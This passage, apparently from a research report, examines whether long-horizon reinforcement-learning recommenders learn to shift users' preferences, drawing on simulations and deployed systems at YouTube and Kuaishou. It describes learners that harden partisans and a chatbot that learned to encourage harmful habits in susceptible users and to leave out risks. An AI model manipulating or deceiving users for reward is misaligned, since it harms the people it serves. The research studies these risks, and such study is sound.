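The separation is incomplete. If a user acquired a taste for games, the recommender would soon show them more games, so part of the change in the user would appear as a change in recommendations. Luo and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule out a change in users' preferences, and their formal model doesn't test for one because it treats preferences as fixed. They also report that the ranker increased celebrity content most for users who had previously received a moderate amount, as their explanation predicts, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance.

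Even with these doubts, the experiment is a reason to interpret long-run data carefully. People's behavior moved in the opposite direction from the campaign's stated aim and stayed that way for at least two months, most likely because the system's estimates about them had changed.

### What an incentive would add

Even if users' preferences drift under a myopic recommender anyway, it still matters whether the recommender has an incentive to shift them. An incentive affects where the preferences end up, how fast they get there and what the system will subject users to along the way.

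When a system has no incentive to shift preferences, the direction of drift depends on what is popular now, and the result can be bad for the platform as well as the user. Suppose that in the A/B example a user who has just seen an A clicks on another A with probability 0.5 and on a B with probability 0.55, but a user who has just seen a B is jaded and clicks on A with probability 0.3 and on B with probability 0.35. Starting with a user who has just seen an A, the myopic system shows B every time and gets 3.7 expected clicks from ten recommendations, whereas always showing A would get 5.0. A system with a discount factor above 0.25 would keep showing A, so a longer horizon can protect a preference that a myopic system would erode.

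A far-sighted system steers every user it can influence towards the tastes that bring it the most reward. Preferences that shift only as a side effect have no such shared direction. The shift will often still benefit the platform, because in the models that produce the most drift, people also click more on things they have grown to like.

Estimates from Jiang and colleagues' simulation suggest that most of the drift can come from maximising immediate clicks, with growth-seeking adding a smaller amount. That ratio depends on a model in which the most-liked items also tend to become better liked. It would be different where the most profitable tastes are ones that users don't yet have. For people who care about the drift itself, how fast it happens may matter more than what causes it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how quickly a system may shift preferences relative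 to a baseline, and it counts both intended shifts and by-products of optimisation.

Short-horizon and long-horizon systems differ most clearly when making a user more profitable requires first showing them items they don't want. In the original A/B example, a single B changed the user's taste. Suppose instead that it takes n Bs in a row, each with a click probability of 0.4 when an A would have had 0.5, before the probability for B rises to 0.8. A system with discount factor γ gains from changing the user's taste if γⁿ exceeds 0.25. At γ = 0.9, the system would show as many as thirteen unwanted items in a row to do so. At γ = 0.4 it would show one, and a myopic system would show none.

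A myopic system may still move a user across such a gap by accident, as the noisy version of Oracle did. Suppose that one B is again enough to change the user's taste, and that the system explores by picking at random between A and B a tenth of the time. Occasionally it shows a B to a user who prefers A, the user's taste changes, and the system keeps showing B. But a later random A moves the user back just as easily, and the system returns to showing A. Over a long period, the user spends half the time with each taste. A far-sighted system that explored equally often would correct each random A at the next opportunity and keep the user on B 95% of the time.

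## What do long-horizon learners do to simulated users that short-horizon ones do not?

In the examples so far, the far-sighted system's profitable sequence followed from probabilities set in advance. Two research teams have instead let learners search for such sequences by trial and error on simulated users.

### A learner that hardens partisans

Kasirzadeh and Evans begin with a causal diagram in which the system's state is its record of a user's clicks. The diagram also includes the interests behind those clicks as a variable, θ, that the system never observes. Alice and Bob, the students with identical click records, differ in θ. A recommendation can lead to reward through the click it gets, or by changing θ and therefore the user's later clicks.

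Designers want the system to earn reward by choosing items that suit the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it user tampering when the system earns reward by changing θ instead.

They define user tampering as *learnable* when the system has an instrumental control incentive on θ and can raise its expected reward by influencing θ. A system *exploits* user tampering when, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. These definitions roughly match Krueger and colleagues' present and pursued incentives.

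The definition of exploitation is too broad by itself. Suppose the myopic system from the original A/B example explores occasionally and serves users who all start out preferring A. If recommendations had no effect on taste, the system would learn to recommend A after B. Because recommending B does change the user's taste, it learns to recommend B again. Its policy therefore depends on whether recommendations affect taste, although its training never rewarded changing taste. The definition isolates rewarded influence only when tampering is also learnable, which it isn't for a system with γ = 0.

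Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish user tampering from reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the function that computes its reward. A recommender's reward function is a fixed rule that turns clicks into points, and the user is part of the environment. Several proposed remedies for reward tampering require that the system's state contain no trace of what they protect. A recommender can't meet that requirement, because it can't learn without a record of users' responses.

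In the simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A user consists of three click probabilities, one for each type of source. The "strong left" user clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. The "moderate left" user clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.3, centrist ones with 0.25 and right-wing ones with 0.1. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist user clicks on centrist articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with 0.2.

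Whenever a partisan sees an article from the opposing side, the simulation multiplies their chance of clicking on their own side's articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

The learner used Q-learning with γ = 0.999. It observed only how many articles from each source it had shown and how many of those the user had clicked. With left-wing users, the policy it learned went through three phases:

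1. In roughly the first quarter of the episode, it showed mostly left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed what kind of user it had.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, though the user rarely clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often.

Right-wing users got the same pattern with left and right swapped. Centrists, whom the polarisation rule doesn't affect, got recommendations that matched their initial tastes. This exception is good evidence that the learner had picked up how opposing articles affect partisans. The same phases appeared with users it hadn't been trained on, including one whose initial probabilities were 0.5 for left-wing articles and 0.05 for the others.

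### How much was the influence worth?

A myopic system that had identified the strong left user would show left-wing articles all 30 times, because this user clicks on them with probability 0.4 and on right-wing articles with probability 0.1. Replacing the first left-wing article with a right-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks. If that article raises the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles from 0.4 to 0.4(1 + g), the other 29 recommendations gain 29 × 0.4g expected clicks. The replacement therefore increases total expected clicks if g is above about 2.6%.

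Over 1,000 recommendations, an increase of only 0.075% would be enough, provided it lasted. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a small effect, an experiment would need about 42,000 users in each of two groups, with each user seeing 1,000 articles, even if the users were otherwise identical. Large platforms have enough users for this, but their systems choose among millions of items rather than three sources.

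For comparison, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran a simple rule that picks sources at random for the first third of the episode and then sticks to the source with the best click rate. It earned a total reward similar to the learner's. The rule also influences users, because about three of its ten random picks come from the side opposing a partisan user and harden that user by accident. Still, the similar rewards suggest that the learner gained little from hardening users on purpose. If Q-learning came close to the best possible policy, the best policy that leaves influence to chance must score somewhere between the simple rule and the learner, and those two scores were similar.

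The learner still converged on the tampering policy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. They see this as a reason for concern, since training favoured the harmful policy even though a less harmful one was nearly as good. The small difference also means that a platform in this position could stop tampering and do almost as well. With noisier data and more items to choose from, a learner might never find such a small advantage.

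### The same algorithm with two horizons

Carroll and colleagues (2022) compared horizons directly, unlike Kasirzadeh and Evans, who didn't train a learner with γ = 0. In their simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle. As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, an item's value to a user ranges from 1 if it matches the user's preference exactly to −1 if it points the opposite way. All users start with preferences near 130°. At each step, the recommender picks one of six slates, each centred on a different direction, and the user chooses an item from it.

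The probability that a user with preferences u chooses item x is proportional to

s(x) · exp(β x·u),

where s(x) is the share of the slate that x takes up and β sets how consistently the user picks what they like. Carroll and colleagues made β depend on the user's position on the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. Suppose a slate contains equal amounts of a perfect match and an item at right angles to the user's preferences. A user at 80° is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the match, and a user at 270° about 55 times as likely. Users near 270° are therefore more predictable and produce more engagement, much as Russell supposed of people with extreme political views.

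The simulated users' preferences change according to a rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes. Users expect future slates to resemble the current one. They tend to move towards preferences that would make those slates more enjoyable, but give most weight to their existing preferences.

Carroll and colleagues trained a myopic policy (γ = 0) and a long-horizon policy (γ = 0.99) with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, then trained both again with a penalty for shifting preferences. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, judged by their preferences at the time (engagement) and by two other standards. Some sums are slightly off because of rounding.

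| Preferences used to judge the items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Those the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Those the user would have had under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon policy got 31% more engagement than the myopic one. It did so by shifting users' preferences away from where they started and into one small region of the circle. Judged by the users' initial preferences, the items they ended up choosing were worth nothing on average. If the same users had received random recommendations over that time, they would on balance have disliked those items.

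The myopic policy moved users in the same direction, but less far. Its objective did not include later engagement, so the shift was presumably a side effect. Under random recommendations, users drifted the opposite way, towards the nearer peak at 80°, so even the myopic policy reversed the direction in which their tastes would otherwise have moved.

Carroll and colleagues measure a preference shift as the difference between an item's value under the user's preferences at the time and its value under reference preferences. With users' initial preferences as the reference, the shift totals 3.72 for the myopic policy and 7.57 for the long-horizon one. The myopic policy thus produced about half as much shift as the long-horizon one, even though it had no incentive to change preferences. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison of oracles, ranking by current interest alone also produced much of the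 drift.

### Estimating preference change from logs

Carroll and colleagues also propose a way for a real platform to learn how preferences change from ordinary logs of slates and choices, before a new policy goes into service. A neural network reads a user's history and outputs a probability for each set of preferences the user might have next. An assumed model of choice turns these into a prediction of what the user will pick:

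P(choice | slate, history) = Σᵤ P(choice | slate, u) · P(u | history).

Training fits the network's predictions to the choices that users made. To forecast the effect of a new policy, a program takes a slate from that policy, samples a choice from the predicted probabilities, adds the slate and the choice to the history, and repeats. Averaging many runs gives the expected drift in preferences.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps each. Its estimates were about as good as those from exact inference that was given the rules for how preferences change, even when the assumed model of how users choose was somewhat wrong.

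The forecasts were less reliable for the unpenalised long-horizon policy, the kind that most needs checking. The estimated value of its items, judged by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations, was 2.05, but the true value was −1.09. The estimated sum of the three values was 8.91, but the true sum was 6.33. The estimates still ranked this policy well below the penalised one, but they made it look much less harmful than it was. A likely reason is that the policy led users into situations the logs rarely covered.

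Logs from a working platform could be worse in this respect. Carroll and colleagues generated their logs with a varied mixture of policies, half of them close to random. A commercial ranker mostly shows people what they already like, so its logs contain little evidence of how they would react to anything else.

Such logs also make it hard to tell whether a user's history changed their tastes or only reflects them. Suppose tastes are fixed and a ranker shows B mainly to people who like B. In its logs, people who have seen many Bs click on B more often. A network trained on those logs might treat exposure to B as the cause, and a long-horizon learner trained on the simulated users would then try to make other people like B, though their tastes can't change. Real users could get a run of unwanted items because of an incentive that existed only in the simulator.

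### Penalising the shift

The penalised policies maximise the sum of the three values in the table, with equal weights. Moving a user towards 270° raises engagement but lowers the other two values, so it no longer increases the sum.

The penalty reduced the long-horizon policy's engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, below even that of the unpenalised myopic policy. The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05. The penalised policy was trained to maximise this sum, so the increase shows that the training worked but not that users were better off. Training on the network's simulated users instead of the true ones gave similar results. When Carroll and colleagues then tried those policies on the true users, the sum was 15.52 for the penalised one and 3.36 for the unpenalised one.

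With the same penalty, the myopic policy reached a sum of only 12.90. A system has to consider how each recommendation will later affect a user's preferences in order to keep them unchanged, and a myopic policy is not rewarded for doing so.

Neither reference standard is clearly right. Using initial preferences ignores that people's tastes change for good reasons, and a random feed is an odd model of life without a recommender. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when he joins a service, a system that evaluates everything by his initial preferences will show them to him forever.

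### When no taste pays more than another

Both teams built their simulations so that shifting users' preferences would increase the recommender's reward, and both acknowledge this. Carroll and colleagues write that they chose a set-up in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and that real settings may differ. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their environment as a way to test for user tampering, assuming that polarisation is possible. The experiments are therefore good evidence that standard long-horizon algorithms can learn to influence users when doing so increases reward, but they leave open whether influencing real people would increase it.

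*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis by Sparr (2022), adapts Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment for deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. Each simulated user has a political position between −1 and 1, and content comes in seven categories from far left to far right. Content close to a user's position attracts them, and distant content repels them. Users who see too much content they don't click on may leave.

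When the learner earned one point for each click and lost one for each departure, it shifted users' beliefs only a little on average. Users clicked on 60% of its recommendations, compared with 61% for a simple rule that tried different categories and then repeated the most successful one. However, the learner lost fewer users (15% against 20%).

The learner in Sparr's simulation had little reason to push anyone, because the probability of a click depends on the distance between the user and the content, not on the user's own position. An extremist who sees extreme content clicks about as often as a moderate who sees moderate content, so the learner gains almost nothing by turning one into the other. Partisans in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, by contrast, became more likely to click on their own side's articles and no less likely to click on anything else.

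Sparr then rewarded the learner only for clicks on far-left and far-right content. After longer training, the learner drove users to the two extremes, but lost nearly half of the centrists. It often began with milder content, which made users more engaged and so easier to influence. The learner was evidently able to change users when the reward favoured it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, a long enough horizon always creates incentives for influence. In their example, a system that shows Bob conspiracy theories loses 100 points at first, because he dislikes them, and then gains 100 points at every later step, because he has come to believe them. Influencing Bob gives the system a higher total score for any horizon longer than two steps. It would never do so if the system gained no more points per step from Bob after his beliefs changed than before.

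### Users built from data and language models

Simulated users would be more convincing if their reactions came from data rather than a rule the experimenter chose. Researchers have built many such simulators since 2025, some from logs and others from large language models, but no one appears to have used them to repeat the comparison between myopic and long-horizon training. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) surveys earlier comparisons of recommendation algorithms, platform interventions and degrees of personalisation, but not of horizons.

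*SimUSER* (2025) tested whether recommendations change simulated users' tastes. Its 50 language-model agents browsed a film service that recommended only action and horror, and rated randomly selected films after 5, 20 and 50 pages. They tended to give higher ratings to the two genres they kept seeing, particularly after more than 20 pages, and lower ratings to very different genres. A long-horizon learner could exploit such changes. But language models are trained on a lot of text about how exposure affects people, and the agents may simply be reproducing what that text describes. *SimUSER* calls for further validation on other datasets.

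Simulators fitted to real behaviour are usually trained to predict a user's next choice. *Mirroring Users* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to match the distribution of people's choices, given their history and the items on offer. The model could match that distribution well even if it treated every history as evidence of a fixed taste. A learner trained on simulated users with fixed tastes would get no extra reward from trying to change them.

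Some reinforcement learning methods are designed in a way that rules out any gain from changing users' tastes. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), the reward is the predicted response of a particular user with a fixed history, so the learner gets no credit for altering that history. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) simulates whole sessions, including when users drop out. The learner can earn more reward by keeping users from leaving, but it can earn more by changing their tastes only if the simulated tastes can change.

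Other researchers reward preference change on purpose. *ProRL* (2026) trains a recommender to lead users through a series of items towards one the platform has picked. The reward depends on how likely the user is to accept each step and on how much more likely they become to accept the final item. Like Sparr's polarising learner, this system was designed to shift preferences, so it isn't evidence that a reward for engagement would have the same effect. Its method is also gentler than the one Kasirzadeh and Evans's system learned, which relied on articles that users mostly ignored.

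The closest experiments with language-model users concern chatbots. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to maximise approval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users who wanted encouragement for a harmful habit rated a single reply. The chatbot learned to encourage those who would approve, even when they were only 2% of users, and behaved normally with the rest. It could learn this with a horizon of one reply because it was rewarded for pleasing users as they already were.

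In another setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, made up their minds, and then rated a later reply. Users who had gone ahead tended to give higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made many more users go ahead. Here the reward did come from changing users, although Williams and colleagues describe this set-up as unrealistic. Also, unlike a recommender, which has to choose among existing items, a chatbot can compose whatever argument works.

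Williams and colleagues argue that simulated users needn't resemble all real users, because a learner can single out the few people who react as the simulation assumes. The argument also applies to recommenders if a click history is enough to identify those people. Kasirzadeh and Evans's learner did something similar by not targeting the centrists.

### What real users would have to be like

The user model can determine the outcome even when the recommender stays the same. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) used a model from computational neuroscience to simulate users who learn partly by habit and partly by planning. Their baseline recommender was a bandit that maximised engagement. The simulated users mostly became addicted when most content was addictive for them, and gradually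 left the platform when most of it wasn't.

In the two main simulations, long-horizon systems treated simulated users differently from myopic ones. The same would happen with real users only if a system could shift their tastes to ones that are worth more to the platform. The shift must usually also reduce immediate clicks for a while, since otherwise a myopic system would take the same path.

The new taste must also last long enough to make up for the clicks lost in creating it. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, users who become more partisan stay that way. If a tenth of the effect wore off with each further recommendation, showing the strong left user an opposing article at the start would have to raise clicks by about 8% to be worthwhile, instead of 2.6%.

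Changing what users want also depends on their staying while the system shows them items they don't like. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, users stay for all 30 articles however few they like, and in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, they must choose something from every slate. A run of unwanted items is riskier for the system when users can leave. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, a user who keeps cutting back eventually stops clicking altogether, so a long-horizon system could lose more than it gained from influencing such users.

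Finally, the system has to be able to discover the opportunity. Carroll and colleagues sped up training by giving their recommenders estimates of each user's preferences, calculated with full knowledge of how those preferences change. A commercial system lacks these estimates and would have to detect a slow change in taste from noisy click records.

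## How far have platforms moved to long-horizon reinforcement learning?

Several large platforms now use reinforcement learning in their recommenders, and their engineers have described some of these systems in detail. The systems differ so much that we can infer little about their incentives just from knowing that they use reinforcement learning. One may pick videos and be rewarded for what users do over the following days, while another sets a few weights and is rewarded for a single response. A system can benefit from changing users' preferences only if it controls something that affects those preferences, is rewarded over a long enough period to capture the benefit, and learns from data in which the benefit shows up.

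### From nominating videos to ranking them

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube system that learns with REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method Krueger and colleagues used in their prisoner's dilemma. The system is one of several candidate generators, which narrow millions of videos to a short list for a separate ranking model. Training credits each video it nominates with the user's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours. The system could therefore be rewarded for giving the user a new taste that increases activity within those hours, but not for one that takes weeks to form.

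In live tests, changing this system's training to account for users seeing several videos at a time raised watch time by 0.85%. If the system draws K videos at random according to its policy, a video with probability π appears among them with probability 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. At K = 16, a video with π = 20% appears 97% of the time, so the revised training mostly stops raising its probability and raises those of other promising videos instead. Both systems in the test had the same reward and horizon, so the gain is not evidence that looking ahead helps. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that Chen and colleagues never vary the discount factor, and that recommendations do not affect the users in their simulations.

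YouTube tested far-sightedness more directly a year later. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) started with a homepage ranker that scored videos by predicted immediate engagement. For a small share of users, they replaced that prediction with an estimate of long-term engagement, without changing the network's structure or inputs. The estimate includes engagement on later homepage visits, up to an undisclosed number of days. Engagement on a visit after a gap of t is multiplied by γ^(t/c), where c sets the time scale, so the same visit is worth more if it happens sooner. If γ were 0.9 and c were one day, a visit an hour later would count almost fully and one a week later would count 48%.

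In a three-week test, users with the long-term ranker spent more time engaged per session. The two rankers were otherwise very similar, so this is fairly direct evidence that a longer horizon finds something a myopic ranker misses, though that may simply be better videos. In one of Ie and colleagues' simulations, the long-horizon system recommended items of higher average quality than the myopic one. They do not report launching the long-term ranker after the test.

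Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a long-horizon ranker that YouTube did launch, first beside the video a user is watching and then on the homepage and in Shorts. It scores video v for user u as

score(u, v) = p_click / (p_click + p_leave) · lift(u, v),

where p_click is the probability that the user clicks on the video on reaching it in the list, and p_leave is the probability that they give up on the list at that point. The lift is the future reward the system expects after a click, minus what it expects if the user leaves the list. The reward measures satisfaction with the videos people watch, wherever on YouTube they watch them.

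Suppose a user who reaches video X has a 0.2 probability of clicking and a 0.1 probability of leaving, and a click has a lift of 3. For video Y, the probability of clicking is 0.3, the probability of leaving is 0.1, and the lift is 2. X scores 2.0 and Y scores 1.5, so X ranks first even though the user is less likely to click on it.

The first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and a better model of how people scan a list added 0.66%. Neither figure isolates the effect of a longer horizon, because the 0.21% gain is over a formula whose weights YouTube had tuned by automated search, and the 0.66% gain is of one long-horizon ranker over another.

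The ranker trains on the past few days of each user's activity, so a slow change in taste earns little direct credit. It also has only roughly 10,000 parameters, and its inputs are mostly predictions from other models, plus features such as the user's demographics and the video's topic. It could learn that some topics lead to more viewing later, whether because the videos are good or because they leave people wanting more. It seems less suited to planning a sequence of videos that would change what one person wants.

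All three YouTube methods credit a video with later effects only if the user clicks on it. Ie and colleagues assume that what happens next depends only on the video the user chose, and Wu and colleagues adopt this assumption. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the learner hardened partisans by showing them opposing articles that they mostly ignored. A YouTube system would get no credit for the effect of an ignored video, but it could still get credit for a lasting change in taste caused by a video the user watched.

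### Learning from another system's choices

Chen and colleagues' system learns off-policy, which means that its training data record choices made under other policies. YouTube can't let a half-trained policy experiment freely on users, so the system learns from the logs of many recommenders, including its own earlier versions. These logs contain more of whatever those recommenders showed most. To correct for this, training multiplies each logged choice by an importance weight,

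π(a | s) / β(a | s),

where π is the probability that the new policy would choose video a for a user in state s, and β is an estimate of how often the old recommenders chose it. If the new policy would choose a video twice as often, its results count double. In a live test, this correction nearly tripled the share of nominations that went to videos outside the top ranks.

An exact correction would also weight every later choice, because the credit for a video includes the user's response to the videos that came after it. Chen and colleagues leave those weights out because multiplying many of them makes training unstable.

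The service with items A and B shows the drawback of this. Suppose again that each recommendation gets credit for the current click and the next one, and that the user has just seen an A. If the old recommenders followed a B with another B only 20% of the time, the value of a B estimated from their logs would be 0.8 clicks, less than the 1.0 from showing A twice. But under a new policy that always followed B with B, the value would be 1.2. The exact correction recovers this figure by giving each logged B–B sequence a weight of five and ignoring the rest. If sequences were ten recommendations long, though, only about one in two million of those starting with B would contain only Bs, and each of these would need a weight of about two million.

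Without the later weights, the system can miss the value of a sequence that the old recommenders rarely showed. A supervised ranker trained on a long-horizon label has the same limitation.

YouTube's newer ranker mostly avoids this problem by learning on-policy. It trains on a small share of traffic that it ranks itself, and occasionally moves a random candidate to the top. If it detected a user's new taste for B, it would follow one B with another, and the first B would be worth 1.2 clicks in its own logs. On-policy training therefore makes it easier to learn that a change in taste increases reward, provided the extra reward comes within a few days.

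Restoring some of the missing weights seems to help only slightly. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes training a music retrieval system at the Russian company VK. A track earns one point if the user likes it, plus up to a tenth of a point for how much of it they hear. The track also gets credit for later tracks in the same session, with γ = 0.9.

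Weighting up to ten successive choices instead of one raised the estimated reward per session from 0.625 to 0.631. A supervised model trained only on tracks people had liked or heard in full scored 0.618. VK hasn't tested the system on live users, and such offline estimates can be far off. For example, another standard method estimated the new system's reward at 1.47, while the logged sessions averaged 0.59.

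### Kuaishou's reward for coming back

Kuaishou's RLUR system trains a policy directly on how soon users return. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the company has fully launched it.

A session starts when a user opens the app. Each time the app requests more videos, existing models predict eight responses to every candidate, including watch time, likes, follows and comments. RLUR affects the ranking only by setting a weight between 0 and 4 for each response, based on the user's profile, recent behaviour and the candidates' features. The app shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums.

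Let Tᵢ be the time between the end of session i and the start of the next one. RLUR learns to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …,

with γ = 0.95. A network called a critic estimates this sum for a given user and set of weights, and training moves the policy towards weights with lower estimates. Return times arrive late and depend on much besides the videos. A second critic therefore estimates future watch time and interactions, plus a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations, and the two critics count equally in training.

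The effective horizon of a discount factor γ is the sum of its weights, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.95, the horizon is 20 sessions, which is five days for someone who opens the app four times a day and almost three weeks for someone who opens it once a day. The weights shrink gradually, so sessions after the twentieth still carry 36% of the total weight.

The effect of a discount factor depends on how often it is applied. RLUR applies its discount only between sessions, so the first request of a session gets full credit for the user's next return and 95% for the one after. If the discount applied at every request and a session had 20 requests, the first request would get 38% and 14%.

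Cai and colleagues compared horizons in a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs. With a basic version of RLUR that had only the return-time critic, users returned after an average of 2.001 days at γ = 0 and 1.961 days at γ = 0.9, about an hour sooner. Even at γ = 0, every request in a session gets credit for the return that follows, so the comparison shows only the effect of adding credit for later returns, not the difference from a next-item recommender. The full system reached 1.892 days, so its other techniques apparently mattered more than the longer horizon did.

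In the live test, Kuaishou compared RLUR with an automated method that searched for good weights without reinforcement learning. After 100 days, users with RLUR opened the app 0.450% more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. For someone who opens the app five times a day, that would be about one extra visit every six weeks.

The difference in app opens grew over those 100 days. Cai and colleagues attribute the growth to continued training, but users slowly forming a habit could produce the same pattern. The paper contains no measure of preferences that could separate the two explanations.

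RLUR's objective rewards lasting changes in users. Suppose a new taste would bring someone back six minutes sooner after every later session. The discounted savings would total 19 × 6 = 114 minutes. Judged by return time alone, creating that taste would improve the objective even if it delayed the user's next visit by almost two hours. At γ = 0, any such delay would make the objective worse.

Its means of changing users are much more limited. Since the weights can't be negative, a video with lower predictions than another on all eight responses can never rank above it. That rules out most runs of unwanted videos, because a video the user dislikes will usually have low predictions for watching, liking and following. One possible exception is "short view", another of the eight responses, which may be more likely for videos that people skip.

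RLUR can favour some user responses over others. For example, if people who follow more creators come back sooner, RLUR can raise the weight on predicted follows, so the feed shows more videos that lead people to follow someone. If users then become attached to those creators and return sooner, RLUR is rewarded for it.

### Credit for turning viewers into fans

*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes another Kuaishou system, whose reward is closer to preferences. The system estimates the future value of each pairing of a user with an author (someone who posts videos or broadcasts live), counting later clicks, views, follows and virtual gifts. It uses these estimates to pick a multiplier for each candidate item's ranking score, so it can promote a particular author to a particular user, which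 RLUR cannot do directly.

Credit passes from one interaction between a user and an author to their next, regardless of how many other recommendations come in between. In offline tests, a discount factor of γ = 0.9 worked best, giving an effective horizon of ten interactions, which would take months for many user-author pairs. Kuaishou keeps only a limited history for each user, so Li and colleagues could match an interaction with the pair's previous one only 47% of the time. They trained a second network to predict the missing next state, which lets the system learn even from a user's first encounter with an author.

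The system is meant to strengthen what Li and colleagues call the "mutual stickiness" between user and author. Someone who grows fonder of an author will probably click, follow and give more, which all earns reward. The reward can therefore rise directly through changed preferences, but it can also rise because the system introduces people to authors they would have liked anyway.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 20% of users in each of two live experiments. On the live-streaming feed of Kwai, another of the company's apps, revenue rose by an estimated 39%, though the confidence interval runs from 13% to 60%. Streamers there gained about 8% more new followers. On Kuaishou's short-video feed, the system used the expected future value of watch time instead of that of follows and gifts. The effects were much smaller, with watch time up 0.13% and weekly retention up 0.02%.

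Neither experiment shows whether the new followers had acquired a taste or discovered a match. In a simulation in the same paper, the user–author system got clicks on 50% of its recommendations, compared with 59% for a conventional ranker, but its sessions lasted nearly 13 requests on average, compared with two. It gave up immediate clicks for later gains, as a far-sighted system would. Looking further ahead did not narrow what people saw in this simulation, since the system recommended a much wider range of authors than the conventional ranker.

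### Reinforcement learning with a short reach

Some systems use reinforcement learning without planning beyond the current decision. *SaFRO* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Kuaishou's video search, which sets the weights on several predictions once per query. During training, it tries several weight settings for each query, and a separate model predicts how satisfied the user would be with each resulting list. Training then favours the settings with higher predicted satisfaction than the rest.

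The satisfaction measure that this model learns to predict is

r = (1 − F) · [½ exp(−g/τ) + ½ N].

F is 1 if the user rephrases the query, which suggests that the results were poor, and 0 otherwise. The variable g is the time until the next query relative to the user's past gaps between queries, τ sets how quickly the reward falls as g grows, and N is 1 if the user searches again the next day. A user who rephrases the query counts as unsatisfied, even if they return.

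No credit passes from one query's decision to the next, so the system is effectively a bandit with a horizon of about a day. It is more like a supervised ranker with a next-day label than like RLUR. The reward could rise if some results gave people an interest that brought them back the next day. But searchers usually want something specific, and training penalizes any list with an irrelevant result near the top by two points, twice the maximum satisfaction reward. In a two-month test on 10% of search traffic, people rephrased their queries 0.3% less often and watched 0.6% more.

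Generative recommenders, which produce recommendations much as a chatbot produces text, also use reinforcement learning. According to Matveev and colleagues, two that companies have deployed, OneRec and OxygenREC, use it to align the model with an existing ranker, not to optimise long-term reward. A model trained this way will be myopic if the ranker is.

A long horizon can also apply to products instead of people. Rawat describes how the Chinese shopping site Taobao used reinforcement learning to decide which new products deserved more exposure. The state is the product's sales and viewing history, updated once a day, and γ is 0.5, which gives an effective horizon of two days. The system would gain if shoppers in general came to like a product, but its state has no record of individual shoppers, so it can't learn how to change a particular person's tastes.

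Facebook has used reinforcement learning for a simpler choice, whether to send or drop a notification. According to Rawat, the reward counts people's activity and interactions and includes a penalty for sending. The learned policy replaced a supervised system for some notifications because sending one can affect what people do long afterwards. The policy could affect how often people habitually open the app, though it doesn't write or select the content.

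### How much of the pipeline is far-sighted?

| System | What it decides | What earns reward | How far credit reaches | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube candidate generator | Which videos to nominate | User activity, such as watching | 4–10 hours | In production |
| YouTube homepage test | Order of videos | Engagement | Later visits, within an undisclosed limit | Three-week test |
| YouTube Learned Ranking Function | Order of videos | Satisfaction with videos watched | Later viewing, learned from a few days of data | Launched |
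| Facebook notifications | Send or drop | Activity and interactions, less a penalty for sending | Later activity | Launched |
| Kuaishou RLUR | Eight weights per request | Quick returns, watch time, interactions | About 20 sessions | Launched |
| Kuaishou user–author system | A multiplier for each candidate | Clicks, views, follows, gifts | Later interactions with the same author | Live tests on 20% of users |
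| Kuaishou search | Weights for each query | Engagement and predicted satisfaction | Next day | Live test on 10% of traffic |
| Taobao new products | Part of each product's score | The product's future value | About two days | One-week test |
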